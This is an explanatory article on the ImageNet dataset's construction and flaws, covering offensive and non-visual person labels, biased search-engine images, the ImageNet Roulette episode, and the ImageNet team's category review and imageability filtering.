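# Problems in the ImageNet dataset: offensive labels, non-visual categories, underrepresentation and the remedies tried

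## How was ImageNet built, and where did its defects come from?

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million photographs, each with a label that names something in the picture. Computer scientists at Princeton University, including Jia Deng and Li Fei-Fei, announced it in 2009. Researchers train an image-recognition model on one part of such a dataset, adjusting the model until its predictions match the labels, and then test it on pictures that were not used in training. Both steps treat the labels as correct. A model therefore learns an insulting label as readily as a harmless one, and a correct prediction counts as an error if the picture's label is wrong.

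ImageNet was novel for its size. PASCAL VOC, the leading earlier benchmark, had 19,737 images in 20 categories in 2010. That year the ImageNet team launched a yearly contest, the ImageNet Challenge, with 1,461,406 images in 1,000 categories (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). The contest ran until 2017, and ImageNet became a standard dataset in the field. Bernard Koch, Emily Denton and others counted how often datasets appeared in machine-learning papers over five years, according to an article in *Communications of the ACM*. Only eight datasets, including ImageNet, appeared more than 500 times each, while most appeared fewer than ten times.

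Entrants in the Challenge trained their programs on labelled pictures and then submitted up to five guesses for each test picture. Each test picture had one correct label, which the organisers kept secret. The top-5 error is the share of test pictures for which none of the guesses matched the label. Much of the later research reports a stricter measure, top-1 accuracy, which is the share of test pictures for which the program's first guess, the one with the highest confidence, matches the label.

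In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the ImageNet challenge with a top-5 error of 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. With extra training pictures from the full dataset they reached 15.3%, the figure in many accounts. Their program, now usually called AlexNet, was a deep neural network with 60 million adjustable parameters. It learned from the pictures which visual features to use, whereas its rivals relied largely on features that engineers had designed by hand. In 2013 the vast majority of entries were deep networks, and in 2014 the best top-5 error was 6.7%.

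ImageNet's influence also spread through pretraining, which means training a model on a large general dataset before adapting it to a particular task. For example, someone with only a few photographs of each kind of flower they want to classify can start from a network that has already learned to recognise edges, textures and shapes from ImageNet. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, list object detection, image captioning and estimating depth from a single photograph among the tasks researchers have approached this way. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) reports that the benefit shrinks quickly as the data for the new task grow, and that on some specialised datasets, a network trained from scratch on a few dozen examples per category can perform about as well as a pretrained one. Pretraining could still carry a defect in ImageNet into systems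 that never use its categories.

### Two datasets under one name

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that the name "ImageNet" is ambiguous. Researchers who say a model was trained on ImageNet typically mean ImageNet-1K, the benchmark from the 2012 Challenge. The full database, ImageNet-21K, is about ten times larger and also differs in kind. The figures below come from Russakovsky and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024), a history of the dataset's versions.

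| | ImageNet-21K (Fall 2011) | ImageNet-1K (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | 21,841 | 1,000 |
| Images | about 14.2 million | about 1.43 million |
| Categories of people | 2,832 | 3 |
| Overlap | broad and narrow categories together, such as "dog" and "greyhound" | no category contains another |
| Official test material | none | 50,000 validation and 100,000 test images |

The three categories of people in ImageNet-1K are scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player, a trio that Luccioni and Crawford call "somewhat inscrutable". The scandal over slurs and insults as labels for people therefore concerns the full set. There the person subtree, meaning all the categories under "person", holds roughly 1.18 million pictures, or 8.3% of the total. (The Winter 2021 release, which dropped most of these categories, has 19,167 in all.)

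The organisers of the Challenge drew the first 1,000 categories at random from those available in 2010, then removed the obscure ones by hand. In 2011 they changed 321 categories, partly because programs now had to locate objects as well as name them, and a scene such as "New Zealand beach" can't be neatly enclosed in a box. In 2012 they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test finer distinctions. The list has stayed the same since and includes 120 breeds.

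ImageNet-1K has a cleaner vocabulary than the full ImageNet, but its images come from the same process. Its training images come directly from the full set, and the team collected new validation and test images by the same procedure. Faults introduced while searching for or checking images can therefore appear in both datasets. People also appear incidentally in ImageNet-1K's photographs of pets, household objects and sports.

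### Nouns from WordNet

The team began by taking its vocabulary from WordNet, a dictionary database of English that psychologists and linguists at Princeton started compiling by hand in 1985. *WordNet* (Miller, 1995) describes a system that groups words into sets of synonyms and links the sets by meaning, instead of listing words alphabetically. Each set, or "synset", stands for one concept, has a short definition, and serves as a category in ImageNet. "Is a" relations arrange the nouns in a hierarchy, in which a greyhound is a dog, a dog is a mammal, and a mammal is an animal.

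Using WordNet helped the team avoid mixing up different meanings of the same word. A search for "crane" returns both birds and building machinery, and a dataset that used words as labels would put them in one category. WordNet separates the two meanings, and *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) notes that ImageNet-1K also has a category for each. WordNet's hierarchy also saved the team from having to draw up its own list of photographic subjects.

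ImageNet took its categories from WordNet and so inherited its editors' decisions, some of them decades old. WordNet records how English speakers use words, and a dictionary has good reason to include insults, but in ImageNet they became labels for photographs of real people. In 2009 the ImageNet team removed every category whose WordNet definition contained a warning such as "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" or "slur". Yang and colleagues, a group that includes several of ImageNet's original makers, concede that this filter was imperfect. It missed insults that WordNet's editors had not flagged, as well as some categories with an offensive word among their synonyms. The same group later judged 1,593 of the 2,832 person categories unsafe, including some that are offensive only when wrongly applied.

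A second defect, the inclusion of categories that are hard to illustrate, came from the dataset's intended scope. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009), the paper that introduced the dataset, set out a plan to illustrate most of WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun categories with 500 to 1,000 pictures each. The first version covered 12 branches of the hierarchy: mammals, birds, fish, reptiles, amphibians, vehicles, furniture, musical instruments, geological formations, tools, flowers and fruit. Nearly everything in those branches has a characteristic look, yet about a fifth of the 5,247 categories had very few images. The paper gives "two-year-old horse" as an example of a concept that is hard to illustrate by definition, and describes the question of whether a picture can illustrate a concept at all as "much more complex than one would expect at first". The team kept the same method when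 it extended the dataset to people, where far more categories, such as "philanthropist" (an example from Yang and colleagues), have no characteristic look.

### Pictures from search engines

For each category, the team sent the WordNet synonyms to several image search engines. Each engine returned only a few hundred to a thousand images per query, so the team ran more queries. For example, WordNet defines a whippet as a "small slender dog of greyhound type", and its parent categories include dog and greyhound, so the team also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". They found more images by translating the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates, the team had an average of over 10,000 candidate images per category.

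Most of the candidate images were useless, because search engines at the time could not accurately analyse the content of a picture and relied largely on captions and tags. Deng and colleagues estimated that around 10% of the results were accurate. At that rate, 10,000 candidates would yield about 1,000 good pictures, the top of the team's target range.

A later check could remove irrelevant pictures, but even the relevant ones could be unrepresentative. Search engines tend to return the most distinctive pictures of a concept, which need not be typical. The category "Bahamian", for example, filled up with people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. Stock photography adds to the effect with posed pictures of what people expect to see. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research which found that image searches for occupations exaggerate the real imbalance between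 men and women. Searching in five languages and on several engines widened the pool of pictures, but Yang and colleagues still found biases of gender, skin colour and age in many person categories.

Collecting the pictures by search also meant that nobody asked the people in them for permission. The search query fixed the label, so a picture returned for "whippet" could enter the dataset only as a whippet.

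### Confirmation by crowd workers

The team hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to remove the irrelevant pictures. On the project's website, Yang and colleagues report that the work involved over 50,000 workers and over 160 million candidate images. About 14 million images remained, fewer than one in eleven, roughly as expected from a search accuracy of 10%.

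Workers saw one category at a time, with its definition, a link to Wikipedia and a grid of candidate pictures, and clicked on every picture that contained an example of the category. To make the collection varied, they were instructed to select pictures regardless of clutter, partly hidden objects or the number of objects in view.

Workers made mistakes and disagreed, so several judged each picture, and harder categories needed more agreement. The team first had at least ten workers vote on a sample of each category's pictures. From those votes it calculated how likely a picture was to show the category, given any combination of yes and no votes. In an example from Deng and colleagues, two yes votes and no dissent gave a 97% probability that a picture showed a cat, but only 83% that it showed a Burmese cat. A third yes vote raised the latter to 90%. For every remaining picture, the system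 collected votes until the probability passed a fixed threshold.

The rule worked well by its own standard for the 2009 categories. An independent group checked pictures from 80 categories of mammals and vehicles and found 99.7% of them correct. Russakovsky and colleagues later inspected 1,500 test images from ImageNet-1K by hand and found five errors, which is the same accuracy. But the first check did not cover categories of people. Reviewers who ask only whether a label fits will also miss cases where another label fits as well or better.

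The rule let in some concepts that no picture can show because workers applied it to each picture separately, and a category stayed in the dataset as long as a few of its pictures passed. If workers could not agree on any picture of a category, it would end up empty, and Deng and colleagues report that this did happen with some. But with thousands of candidates, a few passes could easily happen by luck or carelessness. If only one picture in a hundred got through that way, a category with 10,000 candidates would still end up with 100 images.

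Some of the errors were systematic. Yang and colleagues point to a "positive bias" in which people asked whether a picture contains a certain thing tend to say yes, especially when the picture fits a stereotype. Since the probabilities came from workers' votes, a bias that most workers shared would have looked like confidence. Requiring more votes helps correct for careless workers but does little to correct for a common prejudice.

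The explanation that Yang and colleagues find most compelling starts with the search engines. Workers who saw a person in Bahamian costume under the heading "Bahamian" had good reason to agree with the label. Their agreement showed that the picture was distinctive, but not that people can recognise a Bahamian by sight, which is what a model trained on the category would in effect be trying to do. For such categories, requiring stronger agreement may make the problem worse, because the pictures that pass are the most stereotyped ones.

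The last defect affects objects as much as people, and it is the main one in ImageNet-1K. Workers never chose between labels and did not know what the other categories were. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) points out that even if they had known, they could hardly have told all 24 of the dataset's terrier breeds apart. A worker who sees the wrong terrier under a plausible name will probably accept it, and the search engine's mistake then becomes the image's official label.

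The procedure also left each picture with a single label, whatever else was in it. The organisers of the Challenge knew this, but checking more than a million pictures for each of 1,000 categories would have meant over a billion questions, which they judged too expensive. They give the example of a photograph of a strawberry and an apple labelled only "strawberry", where nothing indicates which fruit a program should name. To compensate, they allowed five guesses per picture, but top-1 accuracy counts only the first. When Tsipras and colleagues had workers re-examine 10,000 validation images from ImageNet-1K, more than a fifth contained objects from at least two of its categories.

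## Which labels for people were offensive, and how were they removed?

The person subtree of ImageNet-21K had 2,832 categories, and some of their labels were slurs and insults. Anyone could browse them on the project's website for about ten years, but they attracted little attention because most researchers used ImageNet to recognise objects. They became widely known in September 2019 through an essay and an art project by Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, and the artist Trevor Paglen. The ImageNet team said it had already been reviewing the labels for a year, but many press reports credited the art project with the labels' removal.

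### The labels

Crawford and Paglen's *Excavating AI* reports on a two-year study of hundreds of image collections used in AI, with ImageNet as the main example. Much of ImageNet's person subtree was ordinary, with categories for hairdressers, cheerleaders and Boy Scouts. The largest category was "gal", with 1,664 pictures, followed by "grandfather", "dad" and "chief executive officer".

Other categories sorted people by race or nationality, including "Black", "White", "Japanese", "Texan" and "Uzbek". Some were judgments of a person's character or success, such as "bad person", "hypocrite", "snob" and "second-rater". Others were diagnoses and addictions ("schizophrenic", "kleptomaniac", "drug addict") or claims about someone's legal or financial position ("convict", "debtor"). Crawford and Paglen also found many racist slurs and misogynistic terms, along with insults for gay people and people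 with disabilities.

The hierarchy that ImageNet took from WordNet made some of these labels worse. A reporter whom Crawford and Paglen's software had labelled a "first offender" traced that category upwards in BuzzFeed News' *Here's How That Weird Face App Everyone Is Using Works*. It was under "convict", which was under "wrongdoer, offender", which was under "bad person". Since each step means "is a", the hierarchy implies that everyone with a conviction is a bad person. Another branch placed an outdated word for intersex people under "bisexual", and "bisexual" under "sensualist".

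ImageNet attached such words to photographs of real people. A child in sunglasses was labelled "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person", a young woman lying on a beach towel was labelled "kleptomaniac", and a man eating a sandwich was labelled "selfish person". Nothing in these pictures, as Crawford and Paglen describe them, supports the labels. Some of the people would be recognisable to anyone who knows them, so the label is an accusation against a particular person even if no model is trained on it.

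Crawford and Paglen chose their examples for effect and did not count how many labels were offensive. They also wrongly write that the ImageNet Challenge left out the "person" category, although ImageNet-1K has three categories of people. *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (Lyons, 2020) lists errors in their account of a different dataset, a set of Japanese facial expressions that Lyons helped create. But Lyons does not dispute the ImageNet labels, which Crawford and Paglen's readers could look up for themselves. The ImageNet team's own review found far more unsuitable categories than Crawford and Paglen name.

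### ImageNet Roulette

Paglen's studio built ImageNet Roulette to show what a model would learn from these labels. It began as a physical exhibit in March 2019 and became a public website in mid-September. When a visitor uploaded a photograph, the software looked for faces and passed each one to a classifier, a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. If it found no face, it passed on the whole picture. The site displayed the photograph with a box around any detected face and the classifier's label beside it.

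The studio had used Caffe, an open-source framework, to train the classifier only on the person subtree, leaving out proper nouns. This left 2,395 categories, according to the *Wired* article *The Viral App That Labels You Isn't Quite What You Think* (Barber, 2019).

At one point the site produced more than 100,000 labels an hour, according to *‘Nerd’, ‘non-smoker’, ‘wrongdoer’* (2019), a *New York Times* report reprinted by The New Daily. Some users found the labels funny. Tabong Kima, a 24-year-old African American man, uploaded a smiling photograph and got "wrongdoer" and "offender". Jamal Jordan, a *New York Times* journalist, got racial labels, some of them outdated and offensive, for every photograph he tried. Barber was labelled "a nobody" in one result and a "psycholinguist" in another, which suggests the labels had little to do with the person.

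The results are good evidence about the dataset because the words came from the person subtree, and a model trained on it with ordinary free software applied them to strangers' faces. Paglen describes the work on his website, in *ImageNet Roulette*, as a provocation that lets the training set "speak for itself". But his studio's design also shaped the results. This kind of classifier can output only the categories it was trained on, and here every category was a kind of person. No output could indicate that a face reveals nothing about a criminal record. If the studio had trained the model on all of ImageNet-21K, it might have labeled a visitor's sunglasses instead of the visitor.

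These results don't clearly show whether the software treated some groups worse than others. In *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images*, an article in *The Art Newspaper*, Ruiz (2019) reported that white people regularly received absurd job descriptions while people of colour reported slurs. That impression came from results users had chosen to post, and people are more likely to post a shocking label than a dull one. A proper comparison would run similar photographs of people from different groups through the classifier and count the labels for each group, but *Excavating AI* contains no such count.

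ImageNet Roulette also provides little evidence about systems in use. The *New York Times* report connected it with the face-recognition services of internet companies and police departments, but the project tested none of them. Barber notes that models in research and real applications are typically trained on ImageNet-1K, which has none of the insulting categories. ImageNet-21K is used for pretraining, so its pictures of people could affect other models indirectly, but a classifier built to return the labels themselves cannot show whether they do. Barber suggests that widely used models are more likely to have picked up biases from ImageNet's other categories. About 15% of the pictures in those categories also contain people, according to Alexander Wong, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo whom Barber interviewed.

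### The ImageNet team's review

Yang and colleagues asked 12 graduate students in their department to judge all 2,832 person categories. The group included men and women from four countries and what the researchers call "a handful of racial groups". Each student received a spreadsheet of categories with WordNet definitions and entered a number for each category.

| Class | Meaning | Examples in the instructions | Categories |
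|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive (0) | offensive in any context | racial slurs, profanity | 438 |
| Sensitive (1) | not offensive in itself, but may offend if wrongly applied | "Russian", "Christian", "Republican", "woman", "thief" | 1,155 |
| Safe (2) | neither offensive nor sensitive | "lightweight", meaning a wrestler | 1,239 |

Earlier researchers had asked people to rate how offensive words were on a scale, for example from 1 to 10. Yang and colleagues wanted a list they could act on, so they treated anything above the bottom of such a scale as unsafe. The instructions set a goal of "100% precision" for the safe class, meaning that no offensive or sensitive category should be labeled safe, even if the students had to reject many harmless ones. Students were to mark a category sensitive or offensive if they could think of any reason not to include it. Every row of the spreadsheet started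 with a 0, so any category a student skipped would count as offensive.

The students were also told to assume that every category could be shown in a picture. The team checked separately whether this was true, and later recommended against using most of the safe categories because they are not visual.

The review found 1,593 unsafe categories, 56% of the subtree, with 600,040 pictures. The other 1,239, with 577,244 pictures, were "temporarily deemed safe". Princeton's news article *Researchers devise approach to reduce biases in computer vision data sets* (Sharlach, 2020) gives a total of 2,932 categories and an unsafe share of 54%, but these appear to be misprints. Ruiz divides the unsafe categories into 438 offensive and 1,155 sensitive, which agrees with the team's figure of 2,394 safe or sensitive categories.

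Nearly three quarters of the 1,593 categories are not offensive in themselves, although the paper's appendix lists them all under the heading "Offensive synsets". The paper's examples of sensitive categories include "orphan", "Zen Buddhist", "separatist" and "crossover voter". About 15% of the person categories were offensive in any context.

The division also helps explain why the team's 2009 filter, which only looked for warnings such as "derogatory" in WordNet's definitions, missed so much. A definition can be unflattering without containing a warning. For example, one meaning of "lightweight" in WordNet is a person of little significance. Some of the vocabulary was also old. Wong told Barber that many terms people considered acceptable when WordNet began are now "totally inappropriate".

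Even if WordNet had flagged derogatory words more thoroughly, most of the sensitive categories would have remained, because nobody would expect a dictionary to mark "Russian" or "orphan" as derogatory. These words become a problem when someone applies them to a stranger's photograph, a use WordNet's editors had no reason to consider.

### How far to trust the word "safe"

Twelve students from one university department are a narrow group to decide which words offend people. Yang and colleagues cite research in which native and non-native speakers of English judged the same words differently, and in which the judges' gender and race affected their ratings, so a different group might well have produced a somewhat different list. They do not report how many students assessed each category or how often the students agreed. Crowd workers took part only in the later step, rating how easily each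 word calls up a mental image, although Luccioni and Crawford later described the team's filtering as crowdsourced.

The instruction to reject doubtful cases made up for some of this, because a student who did not recognise an insult still had several other reasons to exclude the word. It also removed many harmless categories, but that loss seems acceptable because researchers rarely used the person subtree to classify people.

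Labels were not sorted consistently into sensitive and safe. The instructions gave "woman" as an example of a sensitive label because it classifies people by sex, yet "mother" and "bridegroom" were marked safe. "Taxi dancer", someone paid to dance with customers, was marked sensitive, while "folk dancer" was marked safe. The distinction between offensive and sensitive was also inconsistent. On its website, the team classes negative descriptions of people, such as "racist", as offensive, but the students' instructions list "thief" as sensitive. This second inconsistency didn't affect what was removed, because the team decided to remove both classes, but a category wrongly marked safe would stay in the dataset.

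Yang and colleagues state that "safe" describes only the label, and does not mean it is "possible, useful, or ethical" to infer that label from a picture. "Policyholder" and "epidemiologist" both counted as safe, for example, although neither describes anything visible. The team says on the project's website that identifying swimmers for safety monitoring might be justified, but that the ethics of classifying people need careful thought in each application. It also planned to let visitors report more unsafe categories, since words change in meaning and offensiveness.

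The students also did not review the pictures, and a harmless word can still demean the person it is attached to. Crawford and Paglen describe a photograph, labelled "toy", of a dark-skinned toddler in dirty, tattered clothes holding a doll. A review of words for people would not catch this. In *Large image datasets* (2020), Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane endorsed the removal of the 1,593 categories and urged the makers of another collection, Tiny Images, to remove its offensive nouns. They also called for the removal of pornographic and voyeuristic pictures from ImageNet-1K, although its labels had not caused similar concern.

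### Did the art project cause the removal?

Several press reports in September 2019 presented the removal as a result of the art project ImageNet Roulette, including Hyperallergic's *600,000 Images Removed from AI Database After Art Project Exposes Racist Bias*. The headline says the images were already removed, but the article says that ImageNet "will remove" them. Researchers have repeated this account. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023) attributes the removal of about 600,000 images to the project and the attention it generated. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) says the team took down the "person" category one week after the project's launch.

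The dates tell a different story. Those below come from Yang and colleagues, Crawford and Paglen, Li and colleagues, and Ruiz.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2018 | The ImageNet team starts its project on fairness in the person subtree |
| January 2019 | The team disables downloads of the full dataset, leaving only ImageNet-1K |
| March 2019 | ImageNet Roulette opens as a physical exhibit |
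| August 2019 | The team submits its paper for peer review |
| 12 September 2019 | Crawford and Paglen's exhibition *Training Humans* opens in Milan |
| Mid-September 2019 | ImageNet Roulette opens to the public online |
| 17 September 2019 | The team announces that it will remove the 1,593 unsafe categories |
| 19 September 2019 | Date of *Excavating AI* |
| 27 September 2019 | Crawford and Paglen take the website offline |

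The team therefore shut off access to the pictures about two months before the first exhibit and eight months before the website, so neither can have caused the shutdown. Crawford and Paglen themselves support the team's account, writing that the pictures began to disappear in January and that some categories were gone by the 24th. They had made a backup before much of the deletion. Chris Dulhanty, a graduate student of Wong's, told Barber that he had asked the team for data earlier in 2019 and received no answer. He assumed the ageing website had technical problems.

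The start date of September 2018 is less certain, because the team is the only source for it. The team is also the only source for the statement that the research was "initiated, conceptualized, and executed solely by the authors". Crawford and Paglen had been studying training sets since about 2017. In their acknowledgements, they thank Olga Russakovsky, one of the five authors of the team's paper, among people who had helped with feedback, research or conversations over the years, but they don't say when she helped. The published documents don't show whether the two groups influenced each other in private.

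The art project probably affected when the team announced its plans, but this is unproven, and the team's statement did not mention the project. From January the website had said only that it was under maintenance. The team published its plans five days after the Milan exhibition opened, while the paper was still under review. *ImageNet Roulette*, an entry on the internet-trends site Know Your Meme, records a popular post about the software on 15 September, two days before the announcement. Sharlach, writing for Princeton, credits ImageNet Roulette with bringing "increased attention to these concerns", which is a fairer description than most of the headlines.

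The September announcement described a planned removal, which the team carried out in the 2021 release. Until then, the official site withheld the full dataset, including its many pictures of plants, animals and objects, though Crawford and Paglen note that the web addresses of the original images could still be downloaded.

Crawford and Paglen welcomed the plan as a first step but objected to how the pictures were removed. Paglen told Barber he was surprised the team had taken down so much of the data without an announcement. He and Crawford argue that removing a dataset from its official home does not affect the copies people have already downloaded or the models they have trained. It does make it harder for outsiders to trace a model's faults to its training data. But keeping the pictures online would have continued to expose the people in them to the labels. The team partly met the objection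 by linking in its paper to a list of identifiers for all 1,593 unsafe categories, which anyone can look up in WordNet. Researchers can use the list to study the vocabulary, but they need an old copy of the dataset to see which pictures went with each word.

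## Which labels cannot be judged from a picture?

After the ImageNet team set aside the slurs and sensitive labels, 1,239 of the 2,832 person categories in ImageNet-21K remained. Many of them describe facts that a photo does not show. A policyholder has bought insurance, a philanthropist has given money away, and a great-niece has a great-aunt or great-uncle. Yang and colleagues therefore asked crowd workers how easily each label brings an image to mind. Based on these ratings, they recommended that researchers train models on only 158 of the 1,239 categories.

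### How invisible traits acquired pictures

The 2009 voting rule was meant as a safeguard. It required more agreement for harder categories, so labels that cannot be judged from a picture should have ended up with few pictures or none. Deng and colleagues regarded the pattern of votes as a natural measure of a category's "semantic difficulty".

The safeguard had some effect in the person subtree, but far too little. The 1,081 categories that the team later rejected as non-visual averaged about 410 pictures each, compared with about 850 for the 158 it kept. Part of that gap may be because the web has fewer photographs for obscure words.

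The search engines had selected the most distinctive pictures before anyone voted, as with the costumes under "Bahamian". A search for "philanthropist" might return a man in a suit handing over an oversized cheque, but seldom the same man buying groceries, because that caption would not mention philanthropy. The category fills with pictures of suits and ceremonies, so a model trained on it learns to recognise suits and ceremonies.

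*Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) provides some independent evidence for this mechanism. The researchers downloaded the top 100 Google image results for each of 96 occupations, narrowed the list to 45 with usable pictures, and compared the share of women in the pictures with US employment statistics. When one sex dominated an occupation, the search results tended to overrepresent that sex slightly. People who rated the results or chose the best picture for an occupation also preferred pictures that matched the stereotype.

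Kay and colleagues had to drop firefighters from the occupations they studied. Most of the pictures showed dark silhouettes in uniform, and a majority of the labellers agreed on a gender for only 64% of the pictures. Some labellers still often marked the figure as male. The study concerns only gender, and the exaggeration it found in the search results was small. The evidence on costumes and props comes from individual categories that Yang and colleagues looked at.

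### A scale borrowed from psychology

To find the non-visual labels, the team used imageability, a measure from psychological research on how people process words. Allan Paivio, John Yuille and Stephen Madigan introduced it in 1968 with ratings of 925 nouns on a scale from 1 to 7. Dellantonio, Mulatti and colleagues (2014) reproduce the original instructions in *Measuring inconsistencies can lead you forward*. Participants were to rate a word high if it quickly and easily aroused a mental image, and low if it did so with difficulty or not at all. The instructions gave "apple" as an example of a high-rated word and "fact" as a low-rated one.

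Paivio wanted to explain why people handle concrete words more quickly and easily than abstract ones. He proposed that the mind has one system for language and another for images and other non-verbal experience. A word like "apple" activates both systems, while an abstract word activates only the language system. In line with the theory, imageability in the 1968 data had a correlation of 0.83 (where 1 is a perfect match) with concreteness, a separate rating of whether the senses can perceive what a word refers to.

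The exceptions matter more for ImageNet. Words for emotions scored high on imageability but low on concreteness. The 1968 instructions defined a mental image as a picture, a sound "or other sensory experience", and Dellantonio and colleagues argue that people therefore also counted feelings inside the body. If so, the original scale measured more than what a person can see or a camera can record.

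The ImageNet team used narrower wording. It asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk "How easy is it to form an image (in your mind) of the word?" and had them answer on a scale from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). The team showed each label with its synonyms and WordNet definition, and told workers to look up any word they didn't understand. Its examples of very easy words were "police woman", "ballet dancer" and "swimmer", and its examples of very hard ones were "liar", "perfectionist" and "atheist". It placed "professor" in between, because professors may share some features but can also look very different from one another.

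Workers saw no photographs during this task, so the search engine's choice of pictures could not sway them, as it could in the 2009 votes. But people form their mental images partly from stock photographs and stereotypes, so the new method did not fully solve the problem.

### From ratings to a score

The team checked each worker with control questions, which it drew from a list of 20 categories with answers it considered obvious. Ten of these, including "skier", "nurse", "bride" and "rock star", should get a 5. The other ten, including "agnostic", "delegate", "namer" and "abecedarian", should get a 1. For each worker the team calculated the root-mean-square error:

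error = √(average of (worker's rating − correct rating)²)

The team discarded all of a worker's ratings if the worker's error was 2.0 or more. Someone who clicked 3 every time would be off by 2 on every control question, so their error would be exactly 2.0 and they would be excluded. Someone who always clicked 5 would have an error of about 2.8 over the full list. The check therefore caught people who clicked without reading. It was lenient towards everyone else, because a worker could get four of the 20 questions completely backwards and still pass if the other 16 answers were perfect.

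The control questions also shaped what counted as a good answer. A nurse in ordinary clothes looks like anybody else, so a worker who gave "nurse" a 5 was presumably picturing a uniform. Several of the words with a correct answer of 1 are obscure, so a worker could do well by rating any unfamiliar word low.

Some labels needed more ratings than others for a stable average, so the team used a rule to decide when to stop collecting them. Once a category had at least four ratings, the team calculated the mean and standard deviation (a measure of spread) of all but the latest three. If each of the latest three lay within one standard deviation of that mean, the team stopped and used the average of all the ratings as the score. Otherwise it collected more.

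Suppose that the ratings for a category arrive in the order 4, 5, 4, 5, 4.

| | Earlier ratings | Mean ± standard deviation | Latest three | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After four ratings | 4 | 4 ± 0 | 5, 4, 5 | The 5s lie outside, so rating continues |
| After five ratings | 4, 5 | 4.5 ± 0.5, or 4 to 5 | 4, 5, 4 | All lie inside, so rating stops |

The score is the average of all five ratings, 4.4. The team drew its line at 4, so it would keep this category.

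Yang and colleagues intended the rule to collect more ratings for ambiguous labels, but it can collect fewer. If the first two workers choose 1 and 5, their mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2, so the permitted range covers the whole scale. Rating then stops after the fifth worker, whatever ratings the last three give. The sequence 1, 5, 5, 5, 5 gives a score of 4.2 and the category stays, although one worker in five found it very hard to picture.

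The categories received 8.8 ratings on average, and 72% needed no more than ten. Workers largely agreed about "nurse" and "irreligionist" (a person opposed to religion), so that many ratings is enough to tell them apart. The average is less reliable for labels such as "host" and "waltzer", whose ratings varied widely. If ratings typically differ from the average by one point, the average of nine ratings is uncertain by about a third of a point, which could move a category across the cutoff. Such disagreement is common in the field the scale came from. *Predicting high variability in imageability ratings across age groups*, a study of ratings for French words, found that people disagreed considerably about most of the words and that the average may not be meaningful for the most variable ones.

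### What the team kept

The median score was 2.60, so more than half of the safe labels scored below the middle of the scale. Only 158 categories, with 133,697 images, reached the threshold of 4. The other 1,081, with 443,547 images, scored lower. Yang and colleagues chose the threshold after looking through the results and invited other researchers to adjust it. "Cashier" (4.20), "skier" (4.50) and "rock star" (4.86) scored above it, while "hobbyist" (1.20), "job candidate" (2.64) and "bookworm" (3.77) scored below.

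The team's website announcement of September 2019 gives different figures, with ratings for 2,394 categories, a median of 2.36, and 219 categories scoring above 4. It covers the 1,155 sensitive categories as well as the 1,239 safe ones, whereas the final paper covers only the safe ones. If the ratings did not change in between, about 60 sensitive labels were easy to picture, or one in 19, compared with one in eight of the safe labels. Most of the sensitive labels would therefore have failed for being hard to picture as well as for being sensitive.

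The paper recommended only that researchers avoid training on the 1,081 categories, and said they would be marked in the dataset. The Winter 2021 release of ImageNet-21K removed them, leaving 158 categories of people. Luccioni and Crawford, who criticise much else about that release, approve of the removal, because a model that learns from pictures needs labels that can be judged from the pictures.

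ImageNet-1K did not change, because its three categories of people all passed. "Scuba diver" and "bridegroom" scored 5.0 and "baseball player" 4.6. The team did not rate any of the roughly 19,000 categories outside the person subtree, although labels for other subjects can also be impossible to judge from a picture, as "two-year-old horse", the example from 2009, shows.

### Are visual labels easier for a model to learn?

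Yang and colleagues also tested whether imageability predicts how well a model recognises a category. They thought easily pictured labels might be easier to learn because they correspond to something visible, or non-visual labels might be easier because their pictures showed only a simple stereotype. The second result would have been more worrying, since a model would then learn the stereotypes easily.

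They chose 143 of the safe categories, each with at least 1,000 images and none containing another. They took 700 images from each category for training, 100 for validation and 200 for testing. They then trained a ResNet34, a standard neural network with 34 layers, from scratch to assign each picture to one of the 143 categories.

The network classified 55.9% of the test pictures correctly. Its accuracy was 63.8% on categories with an imageability of 4 or more and 53.0% on the rest. Across all 143 categories, imageability and accuracy were weakly correlated (0.23), with imageability accounting for about 5% of the variation in accuracy. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would arise only about once in 200 times (p = 0.0048).

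The 53.0% accuracy is far above the 0.7% expected from random guessing among 143 categories, so the pictures for supposedly non-visual labels contained patterns the network could learn. Since the test pictures came from the same searches and votes as the training pictures, the network could score well by learning what kinds of pictures the search engine tended to return. Choosing categories with at least 1,000 pictures may also have narrowed the gap. Non-visual categories had about 410 pictures on average, so the ones chosen were unusual and may have been those with the most recognisable stereotypes.

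Yang and colleagues discuss four categories that show how loosely the two measures are connected.

| Category | Imageability | Accuracy | What the pictures contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black belt | 4.4 | 92% | Similar-looking scenes, unlike those in other categories |
| Conversational partner | 1.8 | 20.5% | Varied groups of people talking |
| Bridegroom | 5.0 | 40% | Weddings, in varied compositions |
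| Ancient | 2.5 | 89% | Ancient artefacts, often with no person |

The results for "black belt" and "conversational partner" are as expected. Workers were right to confirm the pictures of conversational partners, since the people in them were talking to each other. But the pictures had so little else in common that the network seldom recognised the category.

"Bridegroom" is easy to imagine, though what people imagine depends heavily on their culture. The network did poorly mainly because ImageNet-21K has two categories of that name. In one, a bridegroom is a man who has recently married, and in the other he is a man taking part in his own wedding. Many of the errors therefore came from WordNet's fine distinctions and reveal little about whether a bridegroom is recognisable. (The category in ImageNet-1K is the man at his wedding.)

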